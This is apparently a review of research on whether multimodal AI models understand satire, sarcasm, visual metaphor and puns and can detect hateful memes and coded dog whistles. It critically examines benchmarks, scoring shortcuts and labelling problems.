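Nandy and colleagues started with 283 drawings from an artist's account on X, each pairing an ordinary situation, headed "Yes", with an awkward or hypocritical one, headed "But". To enlarge the set, they had the image generator DALL-E 3 redraw one or both halves as stick figures. A graduate student then judged whether each new pair was still satirical. The final set has 2,547 images, 1,084 of them satirical.

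Models first had to decide whether an image was satirical. The best accuracy, 57.0% from Microsoft's Kosmos-2, was slightly below the 57.4% a model would score by calling every image "not satirical". Kosmos-2 also had the best F1 score, 59.7, using a different prompt that gave 42.6% accuracy. A model that called every image satirical would get exactly the same F1 and accuracy. Nandy and colleagues credit Kosmos-2's superior visual grounding, but it seems to have called every image satirical.

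The task was also strange. Every "not satirical" image is a redrawn version of a satirical one, labelled that way because one student thought the redrawing had lost the joke. The models were told to answer "Y" only if the combination was "EXTREMELY funny", and many people wouldn't say that of a good satirical drawing.

The explanation task is more informative. Three students judged explanations of 30 images and rated the best model's correct 40 percentage points less often than people's. The researchers also collected 119 real photographs on the same "Yes, but" theme. GPT-4 called 93.3% of them satirical but correctly explained only 46.2%. Google's Gemini called 80.7% satirical and correctly explained 19.3%. All the photographs were satirical, so a model could get full marks for detection by always answering "yes", which makes the explanation scores the better guide.

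In the last task, models were given half of a drawing and had to choose the other half from two options. Gemini did best, with 61.8% correct, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

### An empty seat in a full hall

One of the satirical images is about a theatre ticket with a row and seat number. The hall is nearly full, and the ticket-holder's seat is at the far left end of a row. The ticket-holder has come in from the right and is squeezing past everyone to reach it.

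A viewer first has to notice small, literal details: the numbers on the ticket, the full rows, the one gap and the figure at the wrong end. The viewer then has to connect the two halves, since the ticket shows which seat the person is heading for. Next, the viewer has to realise that the person could walk round to the other side, which the drawing doesn't show. Finally, anyone who has had to stand up for a latecomer will recognise the type of person being mocked.

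Gemini's first mistake was to miss the crowd and describe a row that was empty apart from one person. Without the crowd, it could not identify the inconvenience, and it explained the joke as how pleased the ticket-holder looked.

GPT-4 got further. It described a full audience with one exceptional seat, but placed that seat behind a pole or other obstruction, which isn't in the human description. A blocked view is a familiar complaint about theatres, and the model may have substituted that story for the one in the drawing. Its answer is fluent and has a contrast and a victim, so a reader who hadn't seen the picture would probably believe it.

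Nandy and colleagues attribute these failures to the tiny figures and numbers. That explanation fits Gemini's answer better than GPT-4's. GPT-4 seems to have misunderstood how the ticket, the gap and the person's route are connected, though it may also have failed to see the person.

### Newer models on the same kinds of test

The models in the *YesBut* study date from around 2023. In *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on New Yorker matching and on YesBut-v2, a separate collection of comics despite its name. For each YesBut-v2 comic, a model has to choose the right moral and title from several options. The human scores come from the original studies.

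| | Moral of a comic | Title of a comic | New Yorker matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.7% | 80.5% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 70.7% | 78.8% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84.7% | 83.3% | 61.8% |
| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 80.6% | 82.3% |
| People | 91.3% | 97.5% | 94.0% |

Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, trails people by 7 points on morals, 14 on titles and 32 on New Yorker captions. GPT-4o, from 2024, is the only closed model in the comparison, so the best systems of late 2026 may do considerably better.

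Some of the other scores look unreliable. Gemma-4-31B scored 22.3% on New Yorker matching, barely above chance. On a manga test, the 38-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5 counted the characters correctly 12.9% of the time, compared with 90.9% for the 8-billion version. A larger model is unlikely to be that much worse at counting, so the scoring may have rejected answers in an unexpected format.

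Special training can help models rank cartoon captions. In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL models on writing about cartoon captions, then on worked analyses of what is odd in a cartoon and how a caption makes sense of it. Finally, they rewarded the models for choosing the right caption and for reasoning that referred to what the cartoon shows. The largest model scored 76.1% on ranking, higher than non-experts and every other model tested, including OpenAI's o3. How impressive this is depends on whose taste the model has to predict, because people in the original study scored 83.7% on the crowd's choices and 64.6% on the editors'.

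An example from the same study suggests that matching can be easier than it looks. A giant amoeba sits in an aeroplane seat, and the right caption is "I don't care if he's single-celled, he should have bought two seats." The wrong options include a joke about men in a bar and one about medical bills. A model that knows amoebas are single-celled can pick the right caption without understanding the joke about airlines and large passengers.

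### How hashtags gave sarcasm away

Research on sarcasm has mostly used posts from Twitter. One such dataset, MMSD, contains 24,635 posts with images. It labels posts with a hashtag such as #sarcasm as sarcastic and those without one as "not sarcastic", a shortcut that can badly distort the results.

Qin and colleagues found that RoBERTa, a language model that never received the images, detected sarcasm better than the best existing system that used both images and text. This was partly because sarcastic posts had more hashtags, averaging more than one per post, while the others averaged less than one. Emoji were an even stronger clue, since 80.7% of the different emoji appeared only in sarcastic posts or only in non-sarcastic ones.

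To make MMSD2.0, the researchers deleted hashtags and emoji from the text and had people recheck every post labelled "not sarcastic". The number of sarcastic posts rose from 10,560 to 11,651, so roughly 8% of the rechecked posts were relabelled sarcastic. The researchers then trained and tested models on each version.

| F1 for sarcasm | Input | MMSD | MMSD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Text | 92.5 | 76.2 |
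| ViT | Image | 63.4 | 69.7 |
| HKE | Both | 84.1 | 72.3 |
| Multi-view CLIP | Both | 85.6 | 84.1 |

RoBERTa's score fell by 16 points, and that of HKE, previously the best system using both text and images, fell by 12. Multi-view CLIP, the researchers' own system, fell by only 1.5 points and now scored 8 points higher than RoBERTa, which suggests that the images had begun to matter. The image-only ViT improved, possibly because the corrected labels fit the pictures better.

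It is unclear how much of the fall came from removing shortcuts, because the researchers changed the text and the labels together, and some of the hashtags they deleted were legitimate evidence. For example, the post about loving the city's traffic ended in #traffic_jam, which made one half of the contrast explicit. RoBERTa was 79.7% accurate on the corrected version, compared with 57% for labelling every post "not sarcastic". This suggests that the words of a post still reveal a lot, as they often do to people.

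*MMSD3.0* (2025) extends the task to posts with several images. *SatireDecoder* (2025) criticises such datasets, including MMSD2.0, for testing whether a model detects sarcasm or satire rather than whether it understands them. The paper prefers YesBut, claiming that its drawings have no text to help the model, but nearly half of them contain text besides the "Yes" and "But" headings.

### When the label is right and the explanation wrong

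*I Came, I Saw, I Explained* tested whether eight open models from the Aya Vision, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL families could detect irony, metaphor, exaggeration or other figurative meaning in memes. The models also had to justify each answer, to test their understanding.

The models detected figurative meaning far too often. One of the three datasets includes 495 memes in which annotators found no figurative meaning, yet the largest model of each family assigned one to three kinds of figurative meaning to most of them. The models detected less when given only the text or only the picture, so they seem to treat the meme format of a picture with words on it as a sign of figurative meaning.

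The same bias inflates the F1 scores. In a set of 1,500 memes, 696 are sarcastic, so a model that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of 63.4. All eight models scored between 62.6 and 63.5. In another set, half the memes are metaphorical, so always answering "yes" would give an F1 of 66.7, and the models scored from 66.7 to 70.9. The evidence of ability is better for irony in political memes, where always answering "yes" would give 56.4 and the best model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, scored 69.8.

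On those political memes, irony was mostly in the words. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored 65.4 with the whole meme, 61.8 with the text alone and 23.0 with the picture alone. Some of the drop with the picture alone may be due to the model answering "yes" less often. The study's introduction says irony is mainly visual, but its results and conclusion suggest it is mainly in the text.

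Two annotators rated eight models' explanations of 90 memes on a scale from 0 to 4. The explanations usually covered the text well and agreed with the model's own label, but most models scored lowest on conveying what the poster meant. Three averaged below 2 on this measure.

One meme shows water spilling before it reaches a glass, to represent someone failing to take in information. Every model correctly labelled it as metaphorical but missed the spill, so they explained the picture as information being absorbed, nearly the opposite of its meaning. In another case, Qwen2.5-VL-72B labelled a cheerful meme about planning as sarcastic and then wrote that it contained no sarcasm.

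### Metaphors and puns

Identifying what stands for what in a meme is a stricter test than detecting that the meme is metaphorical. Xu and colleagues built MUnd, a dataset of about 32,000 questions and answers on detecting a metaphor, naming both sides of it and interpreting the meme. In one example, an overloaded truck stands for a phone, and its cargo stands for screenshots that the owner will never use.

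Their model, MetaGPT, is a version of the open model LLaVA-v1.5 trained on MUnd. Because lettering often covers important parts of the picture, it receives the original meme along with a copy that has the text removed, both whole and cut into quarters. MetaGPT scored an F1 of 87.3 on detection, and the next best model scored 68.5. The models also had to name both sides of the metaphor. People checked these answers for 100 memes, and MetaGPT's F1 was only 42.6, while no other model exceeded 4.3.

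MetaGPT's drop between the two tasks is more informative than the size of its lead. The competitors were open models with at most 17 billion parameters, mostly from 2023 and 2024, and had not been trained to list metaphors in the required form. MetaGPT had been trained on examples from the same collections as the test, but it still missed more than half of the correct pairs.

Puns rely on another kind of mapping, between sounds. In Mandarin, the word for "fish" sounds like the word for "surplus", so people can use a picture of a fish to wish someone prosperity. A model could identify the fish and still have no visual clue to that meaning. *PunMemeCN* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of 653 Chinese memes with puns and 1,306 without, along with 2,008 conversations that use them. Models had to detect the puns, judge the sentiment and respond to memes in a chat. They struggled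 most with words that sound alike, even when prompted to reason step by step. A pun could also keep them from detecting potentially harmful content.

### Missing knowledge, missing inference or disputed answers?

Models sometimes miss irony, satire or visual metaphor because they misperceive the picture. Hessel and colleagues measured this by giving the language model T5-11B two sets of descriptions of the same cartoons. It matched 70.8% of captions when people wrote the descriptions and 51.8% when a vision model did. Misperception explains only part of this gap, because the human descriptions also explained what was odd about the scene. Models' vision has improved since then. GPT-4o scores 82.3% working from the cartoons themselves, close to the 84.5% that GPT-4 scored with human descriptions.

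Missing knowledge is the most likely explanation for models' failures on puns and on memes about particular characters or events. *MemeBench* found that web search modestly improved models' explanations of such memes. Missing knowledge is a weaker explanation for failures on YesBut. The people who described its 283 original drawings needed the internet for only 13.5% of them, so most rely on things that ordinary adults know.

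Models may still lack everyday knowledge. In *I Came, I Saw, I Explained*, half the models failed to interpret a meme about people who will pay $1,000 for a phone but resent paying 99 cents for an app. The study attributes this to a lack of social experience. However, a model might know that people resent small charges but fail to connect this with the meme. To find out, researchers would have to ask the model about each separately.

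Evidence that a model failed to make an inference is clearer when it had the relevant facts, as GPT-4 did with the cavepeople. In another YesBut drawing, an expert on TikTok speaks into more microphones than a person who is expert in everything else. The microphones represent public importance, and the drawing mocks a society that values the wrong expertise. GPT-4 identified the difference in expertise but left out the microphones, and described the drawing as mocking people who pretend to know more than they do. Nandy and colleagues call this description close to correct, which is generous because it gets the target wrong.

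More reasoning has produced mixed results, although it might be expected to help if inference is the problem. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning raised detection accuracy on YesBut for only two of five models. The "Thinking" version of Qwen3-VL-8B, which reasons at length before answering, did worse than the ordinary version on morals, titles and New Yorker captions, but much better at detecting dark humour (66.4% against 49.4%). Longer reasoning can correct a wrong first impression, but it can also elaborate on it.

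Models also score lower when the correct answer is disputed. For the political memes in *I Came, I Saw, I Explained*, the annotators' agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study's raters also endorsed some explanations of why a meme was sarcastic when its official label was "not sarcastic". A model can therefore lose marks for a reasonable reading. The same can happen when it has to guess which caption an editor preferred or judge whether a redrawn cartoon is still funny.

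People score 94.0% on matching captions and 97.5% on choosing titles, so disagreement about the answers can't explain why models do worse. The best models in the comparison by Liang and colleagues scored 12 and 14 points lower than people on these tasks, even though the right answer was among the options.

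## Can models tell a hateful meme from a harmless one?

To recognise a hateful meme, a viewer must work out what its author meant and who the target is, much as with irony and satire. The viewer also needs a rule about which attacks count as hate, and people disagree about that rule. A model can therefore fail by misreading a meme, or by reading it correctly but applying a different definition from the one used to label the data. Most published scores do not separate these two failures.

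### The skunk and the roses

In 2020, Facebook released 10,000 memes for training and testing hate detectors. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz et al., 2020) illustrates the design with an example that is rude rather than hateful. The words "love the way you smell today" are a compliment, and a photograph of a skunk is harmless, but together they make an insult. Replacing the skunk with roses makes the compliment sincere. If the skunk stays and the words change to "skunks have a very particular smell", the meme states a fact.

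The two harmless versions are benign confounders, which are harmless memes made by changing only the image or only the text of a hateful one. Annotators tried to make confounders for each hateful meme, to stop models from relying on the words alone or the picture alone. A model that receives only the text has to give the hateful skunk meme and the roses meme the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. A model that receives only the picture has the same problem with the two skunk memes.

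Such a model can still get two of the three memes right, and so can one that calls all three harmless. Half of the 1,000 memes in the test set are hateful, which offsets this. In 40% of the test memes, the hate comes from combining the words and picture, and in another 10%, the words or the picture would be hateful alone. Confounders make up another 40%, and the remaining 10% are unrelated harmless memes.

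Facebook's definition of hate covers attacks on people for characteristics such as race, religion, sex or disability. Attacks include violent or dehumanising speech, statements of inferiority, calls for exclusion and mockery of hate crimes. Insulting a celebrity for other reasons doesn't count as hate. Attacking a terrorist organisation doesn't count either, but equating it with an ethnic group does. After four hours of training in this definition, the annotators had an agreement score of 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

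A different set of annotators labelled the test memes correctly 84.7% of the time. The best of the first models, a version of Visual BERT, scored 69.5%. A text-only model scored 62.8%, and the image-only models scored under 53%, barely better than guessing.

*Learn Before You Judge* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported in September that a specially trained version of the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 83.5%, which appears to be the highest score published so far for a model that judges each meme separately. On a test of 1,000 memes, this is 12 memes short of the human score, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The same model scored 63.4% without special training, so its newer design alone was not enough to bring it close to the human score.

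### Solving the puzzle without understanding the memes

The confounders added to prevent shortcuts created a new one. Facebook held a competition based on the dataset in 2020, and *Classification of Multimodal Hate Speech* (Zhong, 2020) describes an entry that exploited how the memes were related. The insulting skunk meme shares its picture with the fact about skunks and its words with the roses meme, while those two share neither with each other. The hateful meme is therefore the one that links the other two, so a model could label all three correctly without understanding the words or the pictures.

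This rule was about 98% accurate on memes with known labels. Such trios made up about 40% of the memes in the development and test sets. Another 10% came in pairs that shared a picture or a text, and usually one meme in each pair was hateful. For these, Zhong's program labeled as hateful whichever meme the model rated more likely to be hateful.

Zhong also used the rule to label the trios in the test set, added them to the training data, and reached 86.8% accuracy, higher than the human score. Zhong acknowledges that the rules may be of little practical use. Hateful memes on a platform aren't posted together with their two harmless variants.

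Zhong calls this the winning solution, but DrivenData, which hosted the competition, lists accuracies of 70–75% for the top five entries on its *Hateful Memes* page, so the official ranking does not seem to include Zhong's result.

Another possible shortcut works on one meme at a time. *Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020) found that annotators had made most of the hateful memes harmless by replacing the words with a description of the picture, as in the fact about skunks. A model could therefore learn to treat memes with literal captions as harmless. VLMs should be good at recognizing such captions, since they learn from millions of them.

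### Stock photographs and supplied text

Facebook's memes also differ from those in circulation. The company started with over a million images from public social media groups in the United States and found 162,000 distinct memes among them. Annotators removed memes that were not in English or that contained nudity, calls to violence or some other kinds of prohibited content. They also removed memes with slurs, because a slur is hateful whatever the picture shows. This left about 46,000 memes.

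To avoid copyright problems, the annotators then replaced each meme's image with a stock photograph from Getty Images that preserved the meaning, and discarded the meme if they couldn't find one. This must have removed many memes that depend on a particular character or scene. For example, a stock photograph could hardly replace the image of Zhuge Liang with his Oscar.

Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021), in *Memes in the Wild*, compared Facebook's memes with 2,840 from Pinterest. They estimated that 15% of the Pinterest memes were only text and 7% were screenshots, for example of conversations. Facebook's memes all have the traditional format, a picture with words on it. Facebook also supplies the words of each meme as clean text, whereas a program has to extract the words of a Pinterest meme from the image and often makes mistakes.

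Kirk and colleagues ran five of the original models on 540 memes from Facebook's dataset and 540 from Pinterest. The best model had an F1 score of 49.9 on Facebook's memes with the supplied text, 47.1 with extracted text, and 37.7 on the Pinterest memes. They conclude that results on Facebook's dataset overestimate how well models perform in the real world.

These scores are weak evidence of a difference, because the models did poorly on both sets. In each sample, 37% of the memes were labelled hateful, so calling every meme hateful would give an F1 of about 54, higher than any of the five models scored. The Pinterest labels are also unreliable, since they come from search terms such as "sexist memes" and "wholesome". Text extraction is now a smaller problem because current VLMs can read the words in an image. But performance on a test made of stock photographs is still a poor guide to performance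 on memes that use screenshots or famous characters.

### One meme, ten targets

If a model recognises a hateful meme about one group but misses one about another group, the cause could be the group, the type of joke or the picture. *FBHM* (Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark that separates these causes by changing one thing at a time. It contains 5,000 memes, made by varying each of 500 base memes across ten target groups, including Muslims, women, men, immigrants and disabled people.

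The base memes cover 25 rhetorical forms in five families. Some forms test picture formats, disguised wording, or visual metaphor and layout. Others require the viewer to infer a hostile meaning from a mismatch in tone. The last family consists of harmless memes that resemble hateful ones, including counterspeech (speech that opposes hate).

The test uses 4,500 of the memes, two thirds of them hateful. The table compares the models' macro-F1 on Facebook's older test with their results on FBHM. The last two columns are calculated from each model's accuracy and macro-F1, assuming every answer was either "hateful" or "not hateful".

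| | Macro-F1, Hateful Memes | Macro-F1, FBHM | Hateful FBHM memes flagged | Harmless FBHM memes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6 | 50.2 | 74% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70.0 | 52.4 | 65% | 60% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3 | 46.0 | 71% | 78% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, tuned on Hateful Memes | 74.1 | 45.5 | 72% | 80% |
| Coin flip | 50 | 49 | 50% | 50% |

GPT-5-mini flagged hateful and harmless FBHM memes at almost the same rate, so its flags barely help identify the hateful ones. Both versions of Qwen3-VL flagged harmless memes more often than hateful ones. Random guessing would flag both kinds at about the same rate, so something in the memes must have misled the models.

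The errors suggest that the models react to hostile words near a group's name. Many of the hateful memes they missed were ironic or sounded sympathetic, with the attack only implied. Many of the harmless memes they flagged were counterspeech or ironic praise. A meme that makes fun of people who hate immigrants has to mention both hatred and immigrants, so a model that reacts to such words will flag it. The same model will miss an attack written in friendly language. Bhaskar and colleagues found these errors in Qwen3-VL, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. They consider false alarms on counterspeech the most serious for fairness, because a platform that acted on them would silence people who defend the groups under attack.

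### Do the low scores prove that models use shortcuts?

Bhaskar and colleagues say the fall in scores "proves" that models rely on shortcuts specific to the older datasets, but the results for Qwen3-VL count against this claim. If tuning on Hateful Memes had taught the model shortcuts that fail on FBHM, the untuned version should do clearly better on FBHM. It scored 46.0 and the tuned version 45.5, so whatever misled the model was there before the tuning.

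Tuning improved Qwen3-VL's score on the older test by almost 6 points, but none of that improvement carried over to FBHM. The model may have learned shortcuts, or facts and labelling conventions that matter only for Facebook's memes. Reacting to hostile words is arguably a shortcut too, but the model seems to have done that before tuning.

The researchers also made FBHM difficult on purpose by choosing forms that current models "consistently mishandled", so low scores are partly a result of that choice. The scores show that the weaknesses exist but don't measure how often such memes appear on a platform.

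The test is also smaller than it looks. Its 4,500 memes come from 450 base memes, and the harmless ones come from only 150 of these. A model that misreads a base meme will probably misread most of its ten variants, so a few dozen base memes could change the scores considerably.

The test covered only small models. The open models had 8 to 12 billion parameters, and the two OpenAI models were "mini" versions, the newer one from 2025. The strongest models of late 2026 may well do much better.

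Four researchers made and labelled the memes, and mistakes in their labels probably lowered the models' scores only slightly. Two experts independently classified the base memes and agreed closely, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Another researcher later judged 200 of the test memes, half of which one version of Qwen3-VL had misclassified, and agreed with 188 of the labels. Still, people who study online hate may share conventions that a model can't infer from the short definition in its prompt.

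### What 500 examples changed

Bhaskar and colleagues also tried to correct the failures with steering vectors. A language model processes its input in layers, each of which passes a list of numbers, h, to the next. Steering adds another list of numbers, v, at each layer and leaves the model's weights unchanged:

h′ = h + c × α × v

The researchers trained the vector v and its strength α for each layer, then chose an overall multiplier, c. For training, they used 500 FBHM memes made from 50 base memes that do not appear in the test.

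For each training meme, the researchers gave the ordinary model a prompt with 32 other labelled memes and recorded the probability of every possible first token of its answer. They then adjusted the vectors until the steered model gave similar probabilities without the 32 examples, while also making the correct label more probable.

Steering raised the untuned Qwen3-VL's score on FBHM from 46.0 to 72.8. Without steering, the model scored only 48.7 even with 32 examples in its prompt, so imitating it would not have helped much. Most of the gain must therefore come from the correct labels.

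It is less clear what the model learned from the labels. It may have learned to work out who is attacking whom. But the same people made the training and test memes, using the same 25 forms, so the model may also have learned the benchmark's labelling conventions. For example, friendly wording in an FBHM meme often hides an attack, and open talk of hating a group is often counterspeech. Learning to distrust such cues could produce a large gain for a model that starts out flagging more of the harmless memes than the hateful ones.

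The results on the older test support this second explanation. Steering raised the same model's score there only from 68.3 to 69.8, even though the researchers chose the multiplier c separately for that test. A model that had become much better at understanding hateful memes in general should have gained more. Testing the steered model on memes of the same 25 forms, but made and labelled by other people, would be a good way to check.

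Steering also worked less well on other models. On FBHM, it raised scores from 41.5 to 58.1 for the open model Pixtral and from 46.8 to 52.5 for InternVL3.5.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared steering with light fine-tuning, which adds a small set of trainable weights to the model. On the same 500 memes, fine-tuning raised Qwen3-VL's score only from 46.0 to 46.6, and they conclude that it needs more data. But the comparison may be unfair to fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned the version that had already learned from Hateful Memes, its scores on all three of the study's tests returned almost exactly to those of the untuned model. They attribute this to forgetting, but a fault in the set-up could have produced the same scores.

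### Memes together with their posts

Facebook's memes and FBHM's come without any surrounding text, but people on a platform see memes in posts. In *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (March 2026), Xing, Chai and colleagues tested models with and without the surrounding post. Their dataset, M³, contains 2,455 memes from early 2024: 1,400 from a politics board on 4chan, an anonymous forum with little moderation, 526 from X and 529 from the Chinese platform Weibo. Models proposed the labels and people checked them. The final labels classed 1,318 of the memes as hate.

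M³ defines hate more broadly than Facebook does. Its eight categories of hate are religion, politics, race, gender, health status, violence, public health and international relations. One of its examples of hate satirises Europe's dependence on the United States, and another spreads a conspiracy theory about vaccines. Neither would count under Facebook's definition unless it also attacked people for who they are.

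The models had to decide whether each meme was hateful and assign the hateful ones to one or more categories.

| | Hate detection accuracy, meme alone | Hate detection accuracy, with post | Category macro-F1, meme alone | Category macro-F1, with post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 | 67.0% | 73.4% | 64.6 | 59.7 |
| GPT-4o | 86.3% | 85.5% | 60.9 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 86.8% | 86.0% | 68.2 | 62.5 |
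| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.3% | 86.5% | 65.5 | 59.6 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 76.7% | 77.1% | 69.0 | 64.5 |

The post helped Gemini-3 detect hate, raising its recall from 41.7% to 59.9%, though its precision fell from 92.8% to 86.4%. The other models in the table gained little or got worse. On categories, the post lowered the scores of six of the eight models in the study, all except two old versions of the open model LLaVA.

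Xing and colleagues conclude that models struggle to combine a meme with its post. This is plausible, since a post that mentions an election could lead a model to add the label "politics" to a meme about race. However, when models proposed the labels, the prompt for hate included the post, while the prompt for categories referred only to the image, so the category labels may describe the meme alone. A model could then be marked wrong for correctly taking the post into account.

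### Perfect precision, 17% recall

With the posts included, Gemini-3 found 71.1% of the hateful memes from 4chan, but only 10.6% of those from X and 16.9% from Weibo. Its precision on Weibo was 100%, meaning that every meme it flagged there was hateful.

The Weibo sample contains 124 hateful memes and 405 harmless ones. Gemini-3 flagged 21 memes, all of them hateful, and missed the other 103 hateful ones. If a moderator relied on these flags, users would still see about five out of every six hateful memes. The moderator might think the system was excellent, because every flagged meme was hateful, and would only discover the misses by checking a sample of the memes that the model had passed.

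The accuracy figure hides the problem too. Gemini-3's accuracy on Weibo was 80.5%, but a system that approved everything would have scored 76.6%.

Precision was perfect on this sample, but it could also be much lower on a platform. With no false alarms among 405 harmless memes, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 0.7%. If one meme in a hundred on a platform were hateful, that rate would produce about 70 false alarms for every 17 hateful memes found, so only about one flag in five would be correct.

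For comparison, Qwen3-VL-8B found 83 of the 124 hateful Weibo memes and wrongly flagged 4 harmless ones. Most moderators would probably prefer this result, unless the system deleted posts without human review and wrongly deleting a harmless one did serious harm.

Gemini-3 may have understood many of the hateful memes it judged harmless. Hate on the 4chan board often includes slurs, while on Weibo it mostly concerns countries and news events, and on X it is tied to politics and war. A model with a narrower definition of hate than M³'s would judge many of the Weibo and X memes harmless even if it understood them. Poor Chinese can't fully explain the low recall, because recall was even lower on X, where most posts are in other languages. To find out whether the model misunderstood the memes or defined hate differently, researchers could ask it to explain the 103 it missed, or give it M³'s definition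 and test it again.

### What training on hateful memes achieves

Training can teach a model both the background of hateful memes and the definition that the labels follow. The method that scored 83.5% trains its detector in three stages. First, the detector learns to produce the label for each training meme along with an explanation of what the words mean, what the picture shows and how they work together. A model writes these explanations beforehand, after looking up background facts on Wikipedia. The detector then learns to answer only "yes" or "no". Finally, it trains again on memes it was unsure about, learning to prefer the correct label to the wrong one.

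Xu and colleagues compared this with simpler training on Hateful Memes and two other collections, MAMI (about misogyny) and PrideMM (about LGBTQ+ people). The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| | Hateful Memes | MAMI | PrideMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | 63.4% | 56.3% | 58.2% |
| Explanations and labels together | 72.0% | 75.0% | 76.5% |
| Labels only | 75.6% | 78.9% | 77.7% |
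| Three stages | 83.5% | 83.1% | 80.3% |

Training on labels alone produced most of the improvement on MAMI and PrideMM, and more than half of it on Hateful Memes. Training the model to explain and decide in one answer worked less well than training it on labels alone. Xu and colleagues think the two tasks interfere with each other. Background knowledge helped when the model learned it in a separate first stage. Leaving out that stage lowered the score on Hateful Memes from 83.5% to 80.4%.

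Training mattered more than size. After the three stages, a version with 3 billion parameters scored 80.2% on Hateful Memes, while a system built on a Qwen2.5-VL model with 72 billion parameters but no training on labelled memes scored 75.8%. ExPO-HM, another trained system, had a macro-F1 of 81.1, compared with 83.4 for the three-stage method.

Training also improved the model's explanations. Three master's students with experience of labelling hateful memes rated how sound the explanations were on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average rose from 2.1 to 3.7. The model therefore seems to have learned something about what the memes mean, not only which answer to give.

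Such training may not carry over well to other memes. In the study by Bhaskar and colleagues, tuning Qwen3-VL on Hateful Memes did not improve its score on FBHM and lowered its score on MAMI from 78.6 to 74.1. Tuning on MAMI raised its score on Hateful Memes, but only from 68.3 to 70.2. The three-stage method might carry over better, but its published scores come from the collections that supplied its training memes.

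### Duplicates in Harm-P

Even good results on a single collection can mislead if the test includes memes from the training data, because the model may have memorised their labels without learning anything about hate. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) reports this problem in Harm-P, a widely used set of harmful memes about American politics. Many of its memes were duplicated across the training, validation and test sets.

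After removing the duplicates, the researchers had 1,237 memes for training, 159 for validation and 319 for testing. They retrained several earlier systems on the cleaned data and compared them with their own, SHIELD. SHIELD was the most accurate, at 67.6%. PromptHate, one of the earlier systems, scored 49.4%, slightly below the 51.1% it would have got by calling every meme harmless. On Harm-C, a similar collection about Covid-19, SHIELD scored 89.4% and PromptHate 81.3%.

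The low scores on Harm-P may also have other causes. Removing the duplicates left fewer memes to learn from, and political memes may be harder to judge than memes about Covid-19. The researchers also corrected another error in earlier work. Developers save several versions of a model during training and then choose one. PromptHate and another system, ExplainHM, had originally used the version that did best on the test set, which inflates the score. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* instead used the version that did best on the validation set, and gives this as the reason both systems did worse than in their original papers.

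## Do models notice dog whistles and coded symbols?

Unlike most people who make hateful memes, someone who uses a dog whistle wants most of the audience to miss the point. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "cosmopolitan", which most listeners take to mean "worldly" but some antisemites use to mean "Jewish". Listeners who recognise the speaker as a fellow antisemite understand the second meaning. If anyone else objects, the speaker can claim to have meant well-travelled people.

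Some dog whistles replace the name of a target group, as "cosmopolitan" does. Authors use others only to show insiders that they belong to the same group, and the message may contain no attack for a model to find. These signals aren't always hostile. In American politics, speakers use "wonder-working power" to show evangelical Christians that they share their faith.

A dog whistle stops working once outsiders learn it. In the 1988 US presidential campaign, a television advertisement for George Bush featured Willie Horton, a Black convicted murderer who had committed rape while on leave from prison. Critics soon called the advertisement racist. Mendelsohn and colleagues found that the members of Congress who mentioned Horton in 1988 were extremely conservative, but those who mentioned him soon afterwards were more liberal, presumably because they were criticising the advertisement. A model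 that had learned to read the name as a dog whistle would misread the later speeches.

### Why one image is not enough

People who know a code also use evidence from outside the image, such as who posted it, where, when and in reply to what. A classifier that judges one image at a time doesn't have this evidence. Suppose 1,000 people post near-identical photographs of a hand sign, and 50 of them mean it as a racist signal. Even with better image recognition, the classifier couldn't reliably tell those 50 from the rest. It could flag all the photographs and be wrong 950 times, or flag none and miss all 50.

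A classifier is more likely to recognize a coded message when an image contains several clues, such as a rune beside a rifle and a slogan, but it must still link each clue to its meaning for the group that uses it.

### What GPT-3 knew in 2023

Most research on whether AI systems detect dog whistles uses text. Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of 340 dog whistles, mostly from American politics, and tested whether GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, could explain them. Some prompts defined "dog whistle", and some hinted at a hidden meaning by asking what a term "secretly" means. The table gives the share of answers that contained the hidden meaning.

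| | Without "secretly" | With "secretly" |
|---|---|---|
| No definition | 8.5% | 29.6% |
| With a definition | 43.7% | 54.3% |

GPT-3 could evidently identify many hidden meanings, but only when prompted. This is a problem for moderation because moderators can't ask about a code they don't know.

The model also did worse on terms from the internet, which it explained in 29.4% of answers, than on terms politicians use, which it explained in 56.0%. When asked to list dog whistles, it produced 69.4% of the political ones in the glossary but only 12.9% of the online ones. The only symbol it listed was the triple parentheses that antisemites put around Jewish names.

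### Telling coded uses from ordinary ones

A model can know what a code means and still fail to notice when someone is using it. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (Kruk, Marchini and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 100 sentences, half of which contained a dog whistle. The table shows the accuracy of crowdworkers and of models given a few examples in the prompt.

| | Crowdworkers | GPT-4 | Gemini |
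|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a dog whistle? | 66.8% | 86.6% | 86.7% |
| Which word is it? | 49.0% | 71.1% | 75.5% |
| What does it mean? | 47.3% | 67.0% | 73.5% |

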